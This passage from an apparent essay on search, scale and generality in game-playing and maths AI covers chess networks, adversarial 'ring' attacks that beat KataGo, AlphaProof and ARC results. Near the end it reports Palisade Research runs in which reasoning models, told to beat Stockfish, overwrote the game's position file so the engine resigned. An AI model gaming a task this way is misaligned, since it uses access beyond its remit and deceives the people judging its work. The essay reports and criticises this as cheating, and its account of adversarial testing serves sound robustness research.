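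When several moves all seemed certain to win, nothing made the network choose the quickest, and because it had no record of its earlier moves, it could switch back and forth between winning plans. Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to pick the move when the network's five best moves all had an estimated winning chance above 99 percent and Stockfish's evaluation agreed. The network's rating therefore depends slightly on search, but only in positions that were already winning.

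### How far search and learned judgement can replace each other

Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament that included two other neural programs with and without search:

| Player | Search | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | None | 1,777 |
| AlphaZero | 400 searches per move | 2,470 |
| Leela, policy only | None | 2,292 |
| Leela | 400 searches per move | 2,858 |
| Largest network of Ruoss and colleagues | None | 2,299 |
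| Stockfish 16, the source of the estimates | 0.05 seconds per legal move | 2,711 |

Leela's policy without search is much stronger than AlphaZero's and comes within 200 points of AlphaZero with search. When Leela used its value estimate to compare the positions after each legal move, it scored 2,418, which is 52 points below AlphaZero with 400 searches. It evaluated only about 30 positions per move, so more accurate evaluation replaced most of the search.

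The policy learns from search results, so its weights partly store what once took hundreds of searches to find. More training can therefore lead to the same move as more search.

Networks have not fully replaced search, though. Ruoss and colleagues' largest network remained 412 points behind the version of Stockfish used to train it, and they couldn't tell whether a larger network would close the gap. Search can also correct a network's mistakes. Sandmann and colleagues looked at puzzles that Leela's network solved in a middle layer but then got wrong, and found that 93 percent of the visits in the search used to train it went to the right move.

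Search also affects what a network has to learn. When McGrath and colleagues looked at the probe's largest errors on Stockfish's score, they found 12 positions where the probe favoured White much more than Stockfish's score did. White could capture Black's queen in all 12. Stockfish's evaluation function doesn't need to account for this, because Stockfish's search will play out the capture. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the threat itself.

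### Concepts that AlphaZero taught to grandmasters

Probes for known concepts can't find ideas that humans haven't named. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for such ideas in AlphaZero's activations. They used versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training to select complex positions, and extracted patterns from the activations without starting from a list of human concepts. They also compared AlphaZero's games with human games mathematically and found features that were absent from the human games.

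Four top grandmasters then studied example positions for these concepts, along with AlphaZero's moves, and afterwards did better on other positions of the same kind. Some of AlphaZero's strength therefore comes from knowledge that people can learn, even though they can't search as it does. But the group was small, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with unusual puzzles.

A network could apply a new chess concept in the same way as it applies king safety, so a new concept isn't necessarily a new mechanism. It also doesn't enable AlphaZero to do new kinds of tasks. The researchers, not AlphaZero, turned its activations into chess lessons.

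### Whether scale or design produced these mechanisms

Extra training can change how a network works. AlphaZero's concepts and the Sokoban network's plans appeared during training, while the design stayed the same. But every network starts with random weights, so any successful training has to produce some mechanism. It would be more surprising if a network that already played well later switched to a different mechanism. McGrath's probes don't settle whether this happens, because many human concepts became readable early and the probes could only detect concepts the researchers had chosen in advance.

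The design and the training data also influenced which mechanisms appeared. Leela's program already had a tree search, so look-ahead was new only to its network. The version that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from an earlier model's search results, so training directly favoured networks that could predict what a search would find. The Sokoban network is better evidence that planning can arise from reward alone, but its designers gave it memory and repeated computation, which planning can use.

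The evidence is weakest for network size:

| Study | What varied | Did the researchers look inside? |
|---|---|---|
| McGrath and colleagues | Amount of training | Yes |
| Jenner and colleagues | Nothing, since they studied one strong network | Yes |
| Sandmann and colleagues | Width, depth and training generation together | Yes, but with causal tests on only one network |
| Ruoss and colleagues | Network size, amount of data and depth, separately | No |

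Ruoss and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of depth, by changing the number of layers while keeping the number of weights the same. The network with 4 layers solved 40.5 percent of a set of puzzles, the one with 8 solved 79.5 percent and the one with 16 solved 81.3 percent. This could mean that look-ahead needs a certain number of steps in sequence. In the robot experiments, too, the deeper critic's scores followed the shape of the maze. But a network with 2 layers solved 54.7 percent, more than the one with 4, so something besides depth must have affected the results. Nobody probed these networks to see whether the deeper ones looked further ahead.

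None of these experiments varies size alone and then applies the same probes and interventions to every network. Researchers could train Leela networks of several sizes on identical data, but choosing the puzzles would be difficult. Jenner and colleagues had to use puzzles that the network solved, because a network that fails may not represent the solution at all. But puzzles that a small network solves may be too easy to require look-ahead. Sandmann's layer-by-layer method might avoid this problem, because it can find puzzles that a small network solves in a middle layer and then gets wrong.

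## Weaknesses that more search does not remove

The best Go programs play far above human level. If more computing power gave them an understanding of the game, they should not make mistakes that an amateur would avoid, and more search should remove any that remain. Researchers have tested this on the open-source program KataGo by training other programs specifically to beat it.

### Rings of stones

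In Go, stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the board form a group. The empty points next to a group are its *liberties*, and the opponent captures the whole group by filling the last one. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called *eyes*, is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once.

A *cyclic group* is a ring of connected stones with enemy stones inside. In the attack that beats KataGo, KataGo's stones form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, and the attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the stones inside, which is usually easy. Instead it plays elsewhere until the attacker takes the ring and wins the game.

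In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator suggests why. An eye is false if the opponent can eventually force its owner to fill it. As a rule of thumb, this is the case when the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to the eye, because the stones around it are then connected only through the eye itself. In a ring-shaped group, those stones are also connected around the ring, so two eyes that look false can keep the group alive. Such groups are rare in KataGo's training games, and Wu thinks the network applies patterns from ordinary groups that don't hold for them.

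### The attack on KataGo

For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an *adversary*, a program that plays against a fixed copy of KataGo and learns only from its own side of the games. It could submit positions to KataGo's network but couldn't see the weights. The first adversary got KataGo, which was playing without search, to pass too early and end the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers blocked this with a handwritten rule and trained a second adversary, which found the ring.

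The second adversary used about 14 percent as much training computation as KataGo. It won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move (a visit is one trip down the search tree), enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. In sets of 50 games, the adversary won 82 percent when KataGo used a million visits and 72 percent when it used ten million, which takes KataGo more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. With only 50 games, the true win rate at ten million visits could be anywhere from about 58 to 84 percent.

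The adversary is bad at Go and loses to amateurs. KataGo's network typically estimated KataGo's chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before KataGo lost the ring.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method from the game records and used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving it a head start of nine stones. Other players have since beaten several Go programs besides KataGo with the same method.

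### Three defences

Since December 2022, KataGo's developers have started a small fraction of its self-play games from ring positions. The later networks defended well against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new adversaries, described in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One won 65 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. Wu added positions from this attack to the training data, but another adversary, which used a larger, oblong ring, won 56 percent against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. A third exploited a different mistake, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. This "gift" attack won 91 percent of games at 512 visits but worked less well against deeper search.

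For a second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The defender played 18 percent of its training games against the latest attacker and quickly learned to beat it more than 95 percent of the time. Still, the final attacker won 42 percent of games against the final defender at 65,536 visits. The attacks from different rounds look much alike to humans and are about equally easy to stop, but the network didn't carry over what it had learned from one to the next.

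The third defence was a different type of network. KataGo used a *convolutional* network, in which most layers combine information only from nearby points. Such a network might judge a group piece by piece and, for example, count the same liberties twice as it goes round a ring-shaped group. In a transformer, each layer can connect any two points on the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer that they estimate plays at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits. With 65,536 visits, it lost 78 percent of its games to an adversary retrained against it. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about these experiments, Gwern withdrew an earlier guess that convolutions caused the weakness.

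A network that mixes convolutional and transformer blocks may do better. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues trained one network with only convolutional blocks and another that alternates the two types, both on human games. In games that began from 24 ring positions, the original adversary beat the convolutional network 70 percent of the time and the mixed network 24 percent. However, they didn't retrain the adversary against the mixed network, and KataGo's own defences had also looked good until somebody retrained an adversary against them.

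KataGo has since adopted transformers. *Transformers Are Here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but gives no results for rings. Given how Tseng's transformer did, the new design is unlikely to be a complete defence on its own. In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that extra examples have corrected KataGo's judgement of the vast majority of positions it used to get wrong, but he still considers the underlying problem unsolved.

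### How much search helps

More search does make these attacks less successful. The Elo formula can convert each win rate into a difference in strength, which shows how much KataGo gained from each doubling of its search budget:

| KataGo network | Attack | Adversary's wins with less search | Adversary's wins with more search | KataGo's gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Original ring | 97.3% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million | 41 Elo |
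| December 2023 | Retrained ring | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 | 70 Elo |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | 37 Elo |
| After nine rounds | Final round's ring | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 | 30 Elo |
| After nine rounds | "Atari" attack | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 | 268 Elo |

The "atari" attack also uses a ring, but the adversary leaves many of its own stones one move from capture. This attack almost stops working after three doublings of search. The others weaken slowly as search increases, with no point at which KataGo suddenly starts detecting the threat.

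In the first row, KataGo started 623 points behind. At 41 points per doubling, it would need about 13 doublings beyond ten million visits to cut the adversary's wins to 10 percent. That is about 10,000 times as much search, or more than a year per move on the same home computer. The estimate extrapolates far beyond a short trend, but it shows why Wang and colleagues call search a valid way to improve robustness but not a practical defence against this attack.

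With unlimited visits, the search should eventually examine every line, and the error should disappear. With a limited number, the search relies on the same network both to choose lines and to score them. If the network rates the ring as safe in nearly every position on the way to its capture, the average score stays high and the search is unlikely to follow the line to its end.

Longer analysis can correct errors when people give it enough time and keep the results. Wu trained a network specifically for the small 9×9 board, partly on positions that KataGo had misjudged, and used it to build a book of openings. A February 2026 expansion of the KataGo books made the 9×9 collection about 70 percent larger and resolved various blind spots. But analyzing positions at length and storing the results is practical only for positions that players are likely to reach again.

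### A fortress in chess

Chess engines have a similar problem with *fortresses*, positions in which one side is far behind in material but the other side can't break through. Suppose that White has a king on e2 and eight pawns, while Black has a king on g7, rooks on a8 and h8, and eight pawns. The pawns stand on these rows, counted from White's side:

| Column | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
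| White pawn | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Black pawn | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

Each pawn is blocked by an enemy pawn and has nothing to capture. Black's rooks can't get past Black's own pawns. White's pawns guard the gaps on the sixth row, so Black's king can't get through either. Black can put a rook in one of the gaps, but White can ignore it. White draws by moving its king back and forth.

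By Shannon's piece values, Black is ten points ahead. A minimax program that counts only material will give this score whether it searches 10, 50 or 90 half-moves, because Black can keep both rooks and White can't win anything. At 100 half-moves the score falls to zero, since a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. The program gets this correct score from the fifty-move rule, without detecting that the wall is closed.

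Here, a program with a good transposition table might search that far, because only about 130,000 different positions can arise without a capture. But if Black had three spare pawn moves elsewhere, each would restart the count, and the draw could be 400 half-moves away. More pieces would also greatly increase the number of positions.

Stockfish's developers claim that version 18 evaluates fortresses "significantly better than previous versions", and they credit changes to the search, including a method that corrects the evaluation using patterns found earlier in the same search. They didn't publish figures, but a position like the one above would be a good test. An engine that recognises the wall should give a score near zero after a shallow search, while one that relies on the fifty-move rule will need to search about 100 half-moves deep. Even if version 18 passes, the improvement will have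 come from a redesign, not a larger search budget.

### Three explanations

The simplest explanation for the failures in Go is missing training data. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible, because KataGo's training opponent has the same weakness and so never exploits it. If this is the whole problem, a network trained on enough rings should also handle rings it hasn't seen.

One of Wu's other experiments supports this explanation. Problem 120 in *Igo Hatsuyōron*, a Japanese collection from the early 1700s, involves a huge group that is one move from capture, though it would be a mistake for the opponent to capture it yet. KataGo's normal networks play the problem very badly. After about half a week of training that always started from this position, a network began to find interesting moves that Wu hadn't seen in human analysis. So KataGo's design can learn very unusual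 positions by training on them, but it hasn't generalised from some rings to all of them. Wu thinks groups, eyes and liberties can combine in too many ways for examples to cover.

A second possibility is that the network represents the board in a way that can't express what a ring is. In that case, more examples should help little, and a network with a suitable design should do much better. A commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* predicted that larger convolutions would only force attackers to build larger rings. The results for mixed networks give this explanation some support. But KataGo now evaluates most of its old problem positions correctly, so its network can represent at least those rings. It seems more likely that the network could represent the general idea but doesn't learn it in training.

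The third explanation is too little search. If it is right, the errors should fade as the search budget grows, which fits the "gift" and "atari" attacks well. In the comments on *Beyond the Board*, Gwern suggested that these attacks push the disaster too many moves ahead for the network to detect. KataGo's developer replied that the "atari" attack is still a ring attack. The same basic weakness can therefore be easy or hard to fix with search, depending on how the attacker exploits it.

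A hypothesis from 2025 combines training data and search. According to McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, extra computation at the time of answering protects a model more if the parts of the attacked input resemble its training data. They tested this on models that read both images and text. In one experiment, an attacker changed an image slightly to make the model produce an insulting sentence, and the researchers tested each model both with and without a warning to ignore any text in the image. They measured how far the attacker was from success, with higher numbers meaning a safer model:

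| Earlier training on manipulated images | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| Some | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Extensive | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The warning helped only the model with extensive training. In further tests, McDonald and colleagues repeated the warning, which gave the model more text to process. This extra computation also helped more when the model was already robust.

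If the hypothesis holds for Go, search should help more after KataGo has trained on rings. The rates in the earlier table are mixed evidence for this. The December 2023 network gained more per doubling than the undefended one, but the May 2024 network, which had more ring training, gained slightly less. Each network faced a different adversary, though, so this isn't a fair test. A better test would run one fixed adversary against several KataGo networks with different amounts of ring training, each at several search budgets.

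### Humans have blind spots too

Stable errors may not show a lack of understanding, since people have them too. Two equal lines look unequal if the arrowheads on one point outward and those on the other point inward, and looking for longer doesn't help. In Go, people had been trying to work out perfect play on a 7×7 board since at least the 1990s, but KataGo later found a surprising move they had missed, which seems to gain Black an extra point. Anyone who thinks the ring attack proves that KataGo doesn't understand Go needs to explain why such cases don't prove the same about humans.

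People can overcome their errors in ways that KataGo can't. Wu points out that rings can fool human players at first, but most grasp the idea quickly once somebody explains it. According to Tseng and colleagues, even an amateur can defend against these attacks almost every time. Someone who doubts their eyes can measure the two lines with a ruler. KataGo can't take in an explanation or decide to count liberties differently. Its developers have to give it more examples, and an attacker can then look for a ring that the examples don't cover.

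## Narrow systems compared with general learners

KataGo's trained network can only play Go, however strong it is, whereas a person who has learned to defend against rings in Go can also play chess or read a contract. The test of new reach is whether any amount of resources would let the network do anything else.

### One algorithm, many separate networks

AlphaZero used a separately trained network for each game, so the label "general game player", which it is sometimes given, fits only its algorithm. The only setting Silver and colleagues changed between chess, shogi and Go was the random noise that makes the program try unusual moves, which they scaled to the typical number of legal moves. Skill at one game didn't carry over to another, and Plaat notes that a network trained for shogi can't play Go well.

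AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, made the method much more general. AlphaZero's search needs the rules of the game to know which position follows a move, while MuZero learns a substitute for the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero's three learned parts. The first turns the program's input into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward. The third produces a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's network does. The search runs entirely on hidden states, which don't have to resemble a board as long as they lead to good predictions.

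MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also played 57 Atari video games and did better than the strongest earlier program on 42 of them. The same algorithm learned all 60 games, but each game had its own training run, so a network that had mastered Ms. Pac-Man would have to start again from random weights to learn chess.

Extra search helped MuZero more in Go than in Atari games. In Go, it matched a search that used the real rules, even at ten seconds a move, about 100 times the search time it had in training. In the Atari games, more search helped only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulations a move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest this was because the learned model of those games was less accurate.

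A single neural network can learn several games. In 2024 a DeepMind team led by John Schultz trained one transformer on written records of chess, Fischer Random chess (which shuffles the starting position), Connect Four and Hex, and it played all four well. All four games were in its training data, so it is less narrow than a network trained on one game but still can't be expected to play a fifth.

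### AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry

The International Mathematical Olympiad allows a more direct comparison, because dedicated systems and general language models have attempted the same kind of problem. Each year, contestants have two four-and-a-half-hour sessions to solve six problems with full proofs. Each problem is worth seven points.

In July 2024 two dedicated systems from Google DeepMind reached the level of a silver medal. The first, AlphaProof, works in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the program treats proving as a game. The position is the known facts and the remaining goals, and a move is a *tactic*, a short command that changes what is left to prove. Each move loses a point, which pushes the program towards short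 proofs. A transformer with 3 billion weights proposes tactics and estimates how many steps remain, and a tree search modelled on AlphaZero's explores the proposals.

A chess program can list every legal move, but a tactic can be almost any line of text, so AlphaProof's network has to write its own candidates. Chess games also all start from the same position, whereas every theorem is a new starting point, so AlphaProof needed an enormous number of theorems for training. A version of Google's general model Gemini translated about a million problems written in ordinary language into some 80 million statements in Lean. Even a bad translation was useful, because AlphaProof could practise by proving or disproving the resulting statement.

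AlphaProof is therefore narrow in what it can do, but general models helped to build and run it:

| Job | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Translating the training problems into Lean | A specially trained version of Gemini |
| Translating the contest problems into Lean | Human experts |
| Suggesting answers when a problem asks for one | Gemini 1.5 Pro, with hundreds of guesses |
| Rejecting wrong answers and finding the proofs | AlphaProof |
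| Solving the geometry problem | AlphaGeometry 2 |

AlphaProof's network also began as a language model. It learned to predict the next token in about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and was then trained on about 300,000 steps from human proofs before it began to practise. Hubert and colleagues call the first stage an essential foundation.

The second system, AlphaGeometry 2, combines a program that derives facts about a diagram by fixed rules with a language model that suggests extra points to draw when the rules aren't enough. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the language model was based on Gemini but trained from scratch on artificial geometry problems. It therefore didn't inherit Gemini's general knowledge.

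AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest, which only five of the 609 human contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving a translated version. Neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof needed two or three days for each of its solutions, so it would have failed under the students' time limit.

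### What more computing power did for the dedicated systems

Hubert and colleagues also tested AlphaProof on past problems with different amounts of computation. They measured it in time on a TPU, Google's specialised chip. "Extra training" in the table means that AlphaProof practised on many variants of the problem it was trying to solve and adjusted its weights as it went:

| Computation per problem | Past Olympiad problems solved | University contest problems solved |
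|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 days of extra training | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 days of extra training | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The first increase, from 2 minutes to 12 hours (a factor of 360), raised the Olympiad score by about ten points. Chess engines get a similarly slow, steady return from longer searches. Earlier versions of the network could not reach 30 percent even with vastly more search, while the final version reached that score with only 300 simulations, so search was a poor substitute for training. The gains were also uneven across subjects, and with the most computation AlphaProof solved 76 percent of number theory problems and 73 percent of algebra problems, but only 20 percent of combinatorics problems.

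AlphaGeometry 2 is an unusually clear example of a system limited by its design. It works only on problems that its programmers' geometry language can express. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Le and Luong, 2025) reports that the first version's language covered 66 percent of the Olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, and that people had to extend the language to reach 88 percent. AlphaGeometry 2 solves 84 percent of all the problems, which is about 95 percent of those it can express. More search might solve the remaining 4 percent, but it can't solve the other 12 percent, because the system has no way to state them.

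The language model's contribution is also in doubt. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports that a program that added extra points to the diagrams at random solved 25 of 30 past Olympiad problems, about as many as the original AlphaGeometry. With simple rules of thumb for choosing the points, it solved 28. At least in geometry, then, a very narrow program can reach the level of a gold medallist without anything resembling general knowledge.

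### General models at the Olympiad

General language models overtook AlphaProof a year after its silver medal. At the 2025 Olympiad, a version of Gemini called Deep Think and an experimental model from OpenAI each solved five of the six problems. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, with no translation into Lean, and finished within the students' time limit.

Calling this version of Gemini "general" needs some qualification, because Google said that it had given the model extra reinforcement learning on mathematical reasoning, a collection of good solutions, and some tips on how to approach Olympiad problems. The models available to the public at the time did much worse, all scoring below 40 percent according to *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on new competitions before the problems can enter their training data. Epoch AI, a research organisation,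 still wasn't surprised by Deep Think's result, because some public models had already come close on the easier problems.

In 2026 two Chinese companies reported perfect scores at the maths Olympiad, Huawei with a system called Celia and the social media company RedNote with dots-note-3.0. Only seven of the 666 students got full marks. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) describes dots-note-3.0 as the lightest of three related models.

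| Year | System | Points out of 42 | Points needed for gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | 29 |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 | 35 |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | 35 |
| 2026 | RedNote's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | 29 |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia | 42 | 29 |

The investor Deedy Das then tried four more systems on the 2026 problems, and all of them scored 42. Three came from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the fourth from Axiom Math, a startup that builds a dedicated prover. Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026) notes that AI agents did the grading, so these scores are less trustworthy than the official ones. But if they are roughly right, the Olympiad is now too easy to show a difference between the two approaches.

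Harder problems don't clearly separate narrow systems from general ones either. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that the company's prover solved 8 of the 12 problems in an American university competition before the contest ended, and the other 4 over the following days. By May 2026, five journals had accepted human-written articles containing its proofs, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). For general systems, OpenAI announced that an unreleased version of its next major model, Astra, had solved ten problems in mathematics and computer science, each with no progress on its main result for at least a decade. Each solution cost less than $2,000. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

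The contest results don't show that breadth of training caused the general models' gains. The 2025 models were a year newer than AlphaProof, were trained differently, and probably used far more computation. Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* reported that the Olympiad's organisers couldn't confirm how much computing power the 2025 systems had used. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat similarly complained that the makers of the 2026 systems hadn't published enough to compare the systems' size or number of attempts. A fair experiment would train two networks of the same size with the same computation, one on mathematics alone and one on text of every kind, and give both the same practice at proofs.

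AlphaProof's results are relevant to whether more computing power widens the range of tasks a narrow system can do. Its score on Olympiad problems rose by 25 percentage points between the smallest and largest computing budgets, but its output at every budget was a sequence of Lean tactics. A language model that writes an Olympiad proof can also explain it to a student or turn it into a computer program.

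### Abstract puzzles

The ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure how well a system copes with tasks it hasn't practised. François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the first in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. It might be to fill in every closed shape, or to move each object down until it hits something. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A later version, ARC-AGI-2, has harder puzzles.

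For several years, the best entries used brute-force search. A programmer wrote a list of operations on grids, such as "rotate" or "keep the largest object", and the computer tried combinations of them until one fit all the examples. The winner of a 2020 competition used this method to solve about 20 percent of the hidden puzzles, while GPT-3 solved none.

More computing power affects such a search as the limit argument predicts. With 100 operations, there are 100 million ways to chain four of them. A computer 100 times faster can search chains of five in the same time. The longer chains will solve some new puzzles, but a faster computer won't find a rule that depends on an idea no combination of the operations can reproduce.

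In 2025 some very small neural networks did surprisingly well. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model has 27 million weights and learned from about 1,000 examples. It consists of two networks that repeatedly update their results, one more often than the other. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) simplified it to the Tiny Recursive Model, a single two-layer network with 7 million weights. The smaller model scored 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, more than general models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro that were over 10,000 times its size.

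The small network keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes. It updates the notes several times, based on the puzzle, the draft and the earlier notes, and then uses the notes to improve the draft. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the network can repeat this cycle up to 16 times. Here too, feeding results back into the same small network does what a single pass could not.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, investigated where the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's score came from. An ordinary transformer of the same size did nearly as well when it replaced the model, so the hierarchy had little effect, while repeatedly refining the answer had a large one. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) likewise reports that later analyses attribute the performance to the repetition rather than the hierarchy.

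The model had trained on the example pairs from the same puzzles it would be tested on, so only the final grid of each puzzle was new to it. ARC Prize also found that the model kept most of its score when trained on those pairs alone, without any other puzzles. This finding matters more for the question of reach because it shows that little of the model's skill had carried over from one puzzle to another.

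The Tiny Recursive Model works the same way. Each puzzle has an identifying label, which the network receives along with the grid. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that the model's accuracy fell to zero when the researchers replaced the label with a blank or random one. The model needs more training before it can attempt a new puzzle, whereas a general model receives the examples in its prompt and has to find the rule with its weights fixed. The two scores therefore measure different things, although they appear on the same scale. Training on the examples is a legitimate way to solve a puzzle, and the small networks need very little computing power, but each one is closer to a collection of solvers for particular puzzles than to a general puzzle solver.

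General models have since scored much higher. In 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation verified ARC-AGI-1 scores of 98 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 52 cents a puzzle, and 97.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

These scores aren't a pure measure of reach either, because many ARC puzzles are public and AI companies can train on them. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that a Gemini model used the standard ARC colours while working on a puzzle, although the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC. The model had evidently been trained on a good deal of ARC material. Companies can also generate similar puzzles for practice. Testing whether a general model can deal with an unfamiliar task therefore requires a new kind of puzzle each time.

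### Chess against general models

In chess, however, narrow engines outperform general language models. In August 2025, Google's Kaggle website held a chess tournament for eight general language models, which received the position as text and had to name a move without help from an engine. Some models lost games by repeatedly proposing illegal moves. OpenAI's o3 won the final 4–0 against xAI's Grok 4. Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human player, commented on the final and guessed that o3 played at a rating of about 1,200.

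If Carlsen was right, o3 would have struggled against software from the 1990s. Rebel 6.0 on a Pentium 90 had a rating of about 2,415. Taking the two ratings at face value, which is generous because they come from different pools of players, o3 would score about one point in 1,100 games:

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{1215/400}} \approx 0.0009$$

By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led Kaggle's chess rankings, and Google reported a large improvement over the previous Gemini models. These rankings compare general models with one another, so they don't show how far the models still are behind the current version of Stockfish.

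A general model's size and release date don't reliably predict how well it plays chess. In 2023 the computer scientist Mathieu Acher estimated that a text-completion model from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family had an Elo rating of about 1,750. Several newer and otherwise more capable chat models had trouble finishing a legal game. Chess records in the training data and the form of the prompt probably explain much of this difference. Ruoss and colleagues' much smaller transformer reached grandmaster strength in blitz because it was trained only on chess. Broad training is therefore a disadvantage if it includes little of what a task needs.

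Schultz's team combined their board-game transformer with a tree search. The resulting system played chess at grandmaster level while examining about as many positions per move as a human grandmaster does. The search program supplied the game tree, as it does in AlphaZero.

A 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, shows the difference in range between narrow and general systems more clearly than ratings do. Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues asked general models to beat Stockfish and gave them access to the computer running the game. Models trained for reasoning, from OpenAI and DeepSeek, sometimes stopped trying to win by playing chess and tampered with the game instead. In some runs, the model overwrote the file that stored the position with one in which it was winning, and Stockfish resigned.

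This was cheating, and it is not evidence that the models were good at chess. Stockfish was running on the same computer and was vastly better at the game, but it could not have done the same with any amount of thinking time, because its only possible output was a chess move. The general model could write commands to the computer because its output was text, and it knew what to write because its training had included a great deal about computers. It also needed access to the computer, and would have lost if it had been given only a chessboard.

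### Varying the breadth of training

The systems in all these comparisons differ in several ways at once. A better test of the view that breadth is the deciding factor would keep the learning method the same and change the variety of tasks. DeepMind came closest to such a test in a simulated world called XLand.

XLand is a three-dimensional virtual playground. For each task, a program generates the landscape, the objects in it and a goal for each player, such as "be near a yellow pyramid" or "keep the black cube out of the other player's sight". *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, a 2021 paper by DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning Team, described the first agents trained there. By the end of training, each agent had played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. The training procedure kept choosing tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at the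 time.

The team then tested the agents on games they had never played, including hide-and-seek and capture the flag. The agents scored at least some points in all but a few of the generated test tasks, and those few were impossible even for a person. They often behaved as if they were experimenting, moving objects around until the goal was satisfied and then stopping. With 30 more minutes of training, they learned some difficult new tasks that untrained agents couldn't learn at all in that time. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, which had practised only one game, gained much less from their experience when they moved to new tasks.

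The next system, AdA, dealt with unfamiliar rules. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team described it in 2023 in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. In the new version of XLand, touching one object with another could turn both into something else, and the agent wasn't told which combinations did what. It got several attempts at each task. Its weights stayed fixed during these attempts, but its network had a memory that carried over from one to the next:

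1. On the first attempt, the agent tries combinations and sees what they produce.
2. On later attempts, it avoids those that destroyed something it needed.
3. Once it has found a sequence that works, it repeats and shortens it.

AdA improved on held-out tasks about as quickly as human players did. It had learned how to learn, much like the mesa-optimisers that Hubinger and colleagues described. This ability arose under the condition they considered favourable, with so many different tasks that no fixed response could cover them.

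The team also tested network size, memory length and the range of training tasks separately, and AdA adapted better when any of them was increased. The result for training tasks is the most direct evidence in this area that breadth itself matters, since the learning method stayed the same. But it doesn't show that breadth helps without substantial computing resources. A large and varied set of tasks takes a lot of computation to get through, and a small network might be unable to make use of it.

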